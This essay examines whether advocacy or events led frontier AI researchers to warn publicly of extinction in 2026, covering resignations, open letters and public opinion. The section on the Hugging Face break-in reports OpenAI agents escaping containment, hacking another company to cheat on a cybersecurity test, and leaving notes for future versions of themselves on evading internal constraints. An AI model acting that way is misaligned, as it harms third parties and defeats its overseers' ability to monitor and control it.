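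Policy people kept listening to Kokotajlo anyway. The law and national security publication Lawfare had him on its podcast to discuss the plan. In August his colleagues published follow-up proposals for American regulation, which Mowshowitz discusses. One would make companies reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety, and another would make them present a case that a system is safe. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. He had signed a call for prohibition less than a year earlier. But he was already well known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President JD Vance had read, so his invitation is weak evidence of how the Senate would treat a less famous signatory.

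MIRI reports similar access. A committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited its chief executive to testify in late 2025, and one of its researchers was asked to address scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General. MIRI described these invitations while asking for donations, which gave it a reason to mention its successes but not any officials who didn't reply.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) deliberately left policy out of its 2023 statement, but in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* it described the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition, as building on that earlier text. The clearest sign of distancing comes from the members of Congress who, according to Soares, praised his book in private but would not do so in public. Ball, by contrast, attacked the call for a ban under his own name and explained what he would prefer. A politician who agrees only in private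 probably has no objection to the policy for advocates to answer.

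## Whether advocacy or events led company researchers to speak in 2026

In September 2026, researchers at frontier developers began to say publicly, under their own names, that the technology they were building might kill everyone. Open letters from advocates of a halt could have led them to speak, but so could other events. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, the models were improving quickly, and some company leaders had already said that progress might have to slow down. These all came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects.

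### Three weeks in September

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, spoke first. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from 6 September, he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that OpenAI's own efforts would not be enough. Axios reported that he also thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in a long thread on X. He had spent three years making models more capable through pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Washington Times (2026), he also wrote that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

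Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him within about a day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes his caveat that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that many people at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the Anthropic replies more shocking than the resignation.

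Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, joined in by 10 September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation, so it was willing to appoint someone who thought most people might die. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also said Coxon was right.

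On 29 September Reuters reported on video testimonials collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Jerusalem Post ran the story as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In one video, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

### Who still had a job, and who wanted a ban

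Pachocki, Hubinger, Marks and Nanda all spoke while working for a frontier developer. Coxon and Turner had left, but only Coxon left because of the danger he was warning about. Turner explained in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he resigned over a military contract, so his resignation should not be counted as a sign of fear about extinction. His campaign inside Google had begun over its sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security.

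Of these speakers, only Coxon raised the idea of a ban, and he did so tentatively, writing that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a temporary ban is closer to a pause than to the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement. In Booth's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, Coxon said he wanted the leading companies, at minimum, to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. The other speakers described the danger or wanted development to go more slowly.

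The company researchers who spoke could have endorsed something stronger. The week before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence altogether. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 68% of likely voters supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The same article quoted five current or former company researchers, and none of the quotations mentions the bill. Company staff evidently felt able to warn of extinction in September 2026, but we can't infer from that whether they would have felt able to call for a ban.

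### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the systems meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Reuters reported that they were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them. Axios later dated the break-in to August, but Scott Alexander had already discussed it in July in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The date matters because it puts the break-in before *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July.

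If the break-in led people to speak, they should have spoken soon afterwards and about containment, and some of them should have been people unmoved by earlier warnings. Sam Altman fits this pattern well. He said the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace AI development. Alexander found this baffling, because Altman had read all the literature on AI risk and should have expected something of the sort. If one hack affected Altman more than years of reading, that is evidence that events mattered more than advocacy, at least in his case.

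Coxon also pointed to events. When Wired asked him why his warning had drawn attention when so many similar ones had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and cited the recent escapes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. In his thread, he argued that such incidents had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to pace development.

The break-in is a less likely explanation for why Hubinger spoke, because someone it had frightened into speaking would probably not stress that present models pose little risk. The July statement is also ambiguous evidence, because its organisers needed time to collect more than 1,100 signatures and may have started before the agents escaped.

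### Faster progress

Perhaps the researchers spoke because the models were improving faster than they had expected. If so, one would expect the people who see unreleased results, including capabilities researchers, to have been among the first to speak, and to have talked mostly about how fast the models were improving.

Events led company researchers to speak in 2026. Pachocki wrote that "internal results" had made him strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Coxon explained leaving to Booth by saying that "it's obvious that things are speeding up" and that they were not under control. Hubinger wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, and Christiano said that recent progress had changed his mind about the risk. Marks observed that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. They probably see more of the newest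 results, although they also risk less by admitting fear.

The dates also fit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said three days later that it had built an "automated research intern". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. Coxon had already arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, so he can't have resigned because of that day's announcement. But he told Booth that he was worried partly by the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, which he had studied at Cambridge.

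Pachocki's account is harder to explain this way. He writes that in mid-2023, early results convinced his team that they could scale up reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". His essay came out three years later. The newer results may have made him surer about recursive self-improvement, but he had wanted to alert people long before he had them. Something else may also have changed, such as what a chief scientist could say without embarrassing his company.

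Company researchers can also see trouble with models that the public cannot use. An internal research prototype took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI deactivated it afterwards. Reuters, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said on 28 September that it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it had launched that month.

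Employees who knew about such incidents had a reason for alarm that no open letter had given them. But the incidents don't make faster progress a likelier reason for researchers to have spoken than the break-in, because a model learning to escape is both a gain in capability and a failure of containment.

### When the boss has already said it

Company leaders may also have made it safer for their staff to speak. In July Alexander thought that *Pacing the Frontier* would show everyone at the companies that supporting a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". If leaders' approval made it safe to speak, we would expect junior staff to have spoken after their leaders, mostly at companies whose leaders had spoken, and to have asked for little more than their leaders had.

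The requests people made fit this explanation best. Employees warned of danger or supported slowing down, and the person who mentioned a temporary ban had just resigned. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, specified that she supported a slower pace in her personal capacity. The pattern across companies roughly fits too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts had endorsed the July statement, but Alexander saw no endorsement from Demis Hassabis or Google DeepMind. Most of the employees who spoke in early September worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and Nanda's video came out three weeks later. This evidence is thin because journalists chose whom to quote.

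The order of events fits less well. Many of Amodei's employees were listed on the July statement before he was. His name was missing when Alexander first saw the statement and appeared later that day, although several of his cofounders were already listed. Hubinger backed Coxon days before Amodei published his own call for a slowdown. Pachocki's essay came out too late to have prompted Coxon, who had discussed his decision with many colleagues before he resigned.

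Coxon's description of those colleagues also makes it less likely that they were waiting for permission. He said people at Anthropic debated the risks openly and broadly agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He thought they stayed because they were fatalistic about the race and believed the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

An employee in that mood already knows that her colleagues agree with her, so she wouldn't learn that from a list of names. She needs a reason to think that speaking would change anything. The July statement or the break-in could have given her one. OpenAI may have been different. Coxon found it more guarded, partly because it leaked more, and said that executives' real views were harder to make out. Its staff would therefore have learned more from a public list.

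Speaking out had also become less legally risky. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public without fear of reprisal, and Daniel Kokotajlo was still bound by confidentiality agreements when he discussed the letter with TIME. By 2026 OpenAI had given up its threat to take shares from departing critics, and California had passed its law protecting some whistleblowers. The people who spoke in 2024 may therefore have done more to help Hubinger and Nanda speak than those who called for a halt, though the two groups overlapped.

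### What advocates can take credit for

If years of advocacy made this kind of speech acceptable, it should have become gradually more common after 2023, and the speakers should have used arguments or phrases from the open letters. The best evidence for this explanation is how Coxon responded to ridicule. After the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called his thread "sanctimonious doomer posting", Coxon told Booth that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since anyone could check what the companies' chief executives had said in public. As an example, Booth cited the extinction statement, which Altman and Amodei had signed in 2023.

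So an open letter that named no remedy helped protect a researcher's standing three years later. It protected him because company heads had signed it, which they had not done for the pause letter. This supports the view that researchers should state the risk and leave the remedy to others at least as much as it supports the view that calls for a halt deserve the credit.

Coxon also said that he was inspired by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, and hoped to do similar work. Advocates therefore had some influence on him, since the group has published a plan for a slowdown, although its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a forecast. Pachocki, Coxon and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said they were speaking mainly because of the models and the pace of progress. Irving told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast" and that he and the rest of the field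 had a duty to be direct. None of them credited the open letters, but people often don't know what made an opinion easier to voice, so this is only weak evidence that the letters didn't help.

Alexander was more generous. In 2022 he had warned that a campaign against the companies might end a useful alliance. In July 2026 he congratulated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the employees' statement, because Yudkowsky had taken up pausing AI when it looked like a crazy cause and had seen it go mainstream. "Maybe it would have happened without his endorsement, but we'll never know," he wrote. He also thought the statement had partly reunited the companies, effective altruists and pause campaigners. If so, the previous three years of campaigning had not destroyed the alliance he had feared losing. Nate Soares thought the statement was too little, too late.

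### Why Coxon reached more people than Hinton

Other insiders, some of them better known, had raised the alarm before Coxon. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's thread, which had more than 100 million views within days, with earlier warnings. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his warning got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and got about a million.

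Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue. A majority first opposed them in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict construction. People already angry with AI companies had more reason to listen when an employee called the companies reckless.

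Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one. On this explanation, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought the Hugging Face break-in and the Navier–Stokes result had dried the ground. He also suspected that Coxon had told safety advocacy groups about his plans and asked them to spread his posts. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert had no proof that Coxon had asked for help, and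 he believed nobody involved had expected so much attention. If Lambert is right about the groups, years of organising had at least given Coxon a network to repeat his message.

Sharma resigned after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Superintelligence Statement had all come out. If they had already prepared the public, his warning should have spread more widely. The break-in, the employees' statement and most of the backlash over data centres came after he resigned. This timing favours recent events as the explanation, although opinion can also build slowly and then shift suddenly, as it does in Granovetter's threshold model.

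Once tens of millions of people had read Coxon's thread, a researcher who agreed with him had a good reason to say so that day. The statements by Christiano, Marks and Turner are therefore not independent signs of a change in the field. Without Coxon, the three researchers might have said the same things months later, or only to friends.

The attention did not obviously raise the standing of safety researchers. Lambert believed that Coxon was sincere and reported that well-established AI researchers had defended him, but that others had attacked him personally. He expected people who want faster progress to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", leaving little room for anyone who worries about cyberattacks but not about extinction. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next, which is a risk for anyone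 who gives a warning but says little about the remedy.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

Some critics think AI companies profit from frightening people, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A profit motive could help explain why a company would tolerate alarming statements from its staff. It also fits the difference between companies' public statements and their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

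Financial gain is a poor explanation for why Coxon spoke out. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if frightening people raised that company's value. But he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested that governments or companies might have to stop improving models for a while. Investors do not usually pay more for a company that may have to stop improving its product.

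Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem, though he presumably had more to gain from a successful share sale. Alexander thought OpenAI's pause in training after the break-in also counted against the marketing theory, because a company would hardly invent an incident that delayed its own products. He promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed to stop training anyway.

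A warning can be sincere even if it benefits the speaker's company. If the companies valued such warnings as advertising, they would presumably reward the people who give them, but employees told Palisade that the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.
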